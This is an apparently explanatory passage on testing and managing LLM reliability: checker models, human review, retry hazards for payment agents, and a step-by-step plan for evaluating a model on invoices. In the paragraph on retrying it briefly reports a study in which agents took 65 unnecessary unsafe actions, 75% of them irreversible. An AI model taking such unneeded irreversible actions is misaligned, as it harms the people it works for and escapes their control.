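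Tools help with the part of a task they take over. A calculator will add up menu prices correctly every time, but it can't fix a price the model misread.

A second model can check the first one's answers. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) describes such a checker's reliability by how often it accepts wrong answers and how often it rejects right ones. Suppose a checker accepts 10% of Astra's wrong answers and rejects 5% of its right ones. The share of accepted answers that are wrong is then about 0.24%, compared with 2.2% without the checker. The checker also rejects about 7% of all answers, and most of those are right. If the checker has the same trouble with pictures as Astra and accepts 80% of the wrong answers, the share of accepted answers that are wrong falls only to 1.9%.

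Checkers are therefore most useful when they have information that the first model lacked, such as the result of a software test. In one experiment that Wang and colleagues cite, agents noticed 91% of tool faults that produced an explicit error message, but only 59% of those that produced a plausible but wrong value.

Training a model specifically to check can help too. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to find the first mistake in long runs, and even the best found it less than a third of the time. The team then trained a small model, Scout, which did better. When Scout chose among several runs by the same agent, the success rate rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on a benchmark of terminal tasks, but only from 75.6% to 78.0% on a software repair benchmark.

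Human review works well for mistakes that people can spot quickly, such as a wrong count of mugs. It is less reliable when mistakes are rare or hard to see. At Astra's error rate, a reviewer would see about 44 right answers for every wrong one, and might stop looking carefully. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which 36 people supervised a coding agent. The participants felt confident but missed defects that caused no visible error, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of specific problems.

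Review can also take a lot of work. In another study that Wang and colleagues cite, two systems differed by only 0.3 points in accuracy when they worked alone, but people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's to reach the same reliability target.

Retrying is safe for a question about a neon sign, but it can be dangerous for an agent that sends payments. If a payment goes through but the confirmation is lost, retrying may send it again. In a benchmark of such situations, simple retries duplicated the action in 53% of trials. Agents can also do damage when they complete the task. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in their runs, none of them necessary and 75% of them irreversible. Payments and deletions therefore have to be checked before the agent carries them out.

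### Should a low score rule out automation?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent needs to be more reliable the more it does without supervision. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, because a person can reject its bad work, but they consider it unacceptable if nobody checks what it does. They suggest that organizations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from a trial to real work.

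The main objection to insisting on a perfect model is that people and existing software make mistakes too. HFE's human raters got about 9% of the seed questions wrong. A company that insists on perfection may keep a process that makes more mistakes than the model would. On this view, the company should compare the model with whatever it would replace.

It is right to compare a model's error rate with a person's, but the comparison has to include what the mistakes cost. Suppose a clerk misreads 3% of invoices and each mistake costs $10 to fix, while a model misreads 2% and each mistake costs $50 because nobody notices it for months. The clerk's mistakes cost an average of 30 cents per invoice, and the model's cost a dollar. The model could still be the better choice if it saves more than 70 cents per invoice in wages, or if a cheap check catches its mistakes sooner.

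A model that misreads a certain layout may also do so in every office that uses it, whereas a tired clerk affects only one pile of invoices. A consistent mistake like this is at least easier to find and fix than a random one. A low HFE score is therefore a good reason to keep checks in place while a company learns which mistakes the model makes on the company's work, but it isn't enough to rule out using the model.

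### How to test a model on your own tasks

Zhao (2026) argues in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that people should assess reliability for particular users and conditions, and distinguishes testing to find faults from testing to estimate how often they will occur. HFE is closer to fault-finding, because its makers looked for questions that models got wrong. A random sample of a user's real tasks may reveal fewer new faults, but it gives better evidence of how often the model will fail that user.

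A wholesaler that wants a model to read totals and due dates from photographed invoices could adapt HFE's method like this:

1. Pick 50 of last year's invoices at random, and have two people agree on the right answers.
2. Make three variants of each, using changes that happen in practice, such as a photo taken at an angle, a reworded instruction, or different amounts in the same layout.
3. Run all 200 prompts six times each, for 1,200 requests, with the same model version, settings and tools that the company plans to use.
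4. Calculate the share of single answers that are right and the family pass^4 score, and report them together with a list of the families that had mistakes.
5. Give the same invoices to the people or software that do the job now.

Comparing the two scores shows whether a model's mistakes are scattered or concentrated, which neither score shows alone. Suppose the model gets 98% of single answers right. If its mistakes are scattered evenly, it will pass about 72% of families, and a majority vote of three should raise its accuracy to about 99.9%. If it passes 95% of families, its mistakes are concentrated in a few kinds of invoice, and the company can send those invoices to a person.

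Fifty families are enough to find common problems but not to prove that failures are rare. Even if the model passed all 50, it might still fail up to 5.8% of families in the long run, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that it fails fewer than 1%, the company would need to test 299 families without a failure. Running the same 50 more often would not solve this, because most of the uncertainty comes from invoices the test didn't include.

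The company should repeat the test whenever the model or its settings change. It can also keep a collection of invoices the model got wrong, to check whether a new version gets them right. These should stay out of the random sample, because adding them would make the model look worse than it is. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) warns that rankings of agents can change with the choice of tasks, the mix of difficulty and the judge. To compare two models fairly, the company should give them the same invoices and grade their answers in the same way.
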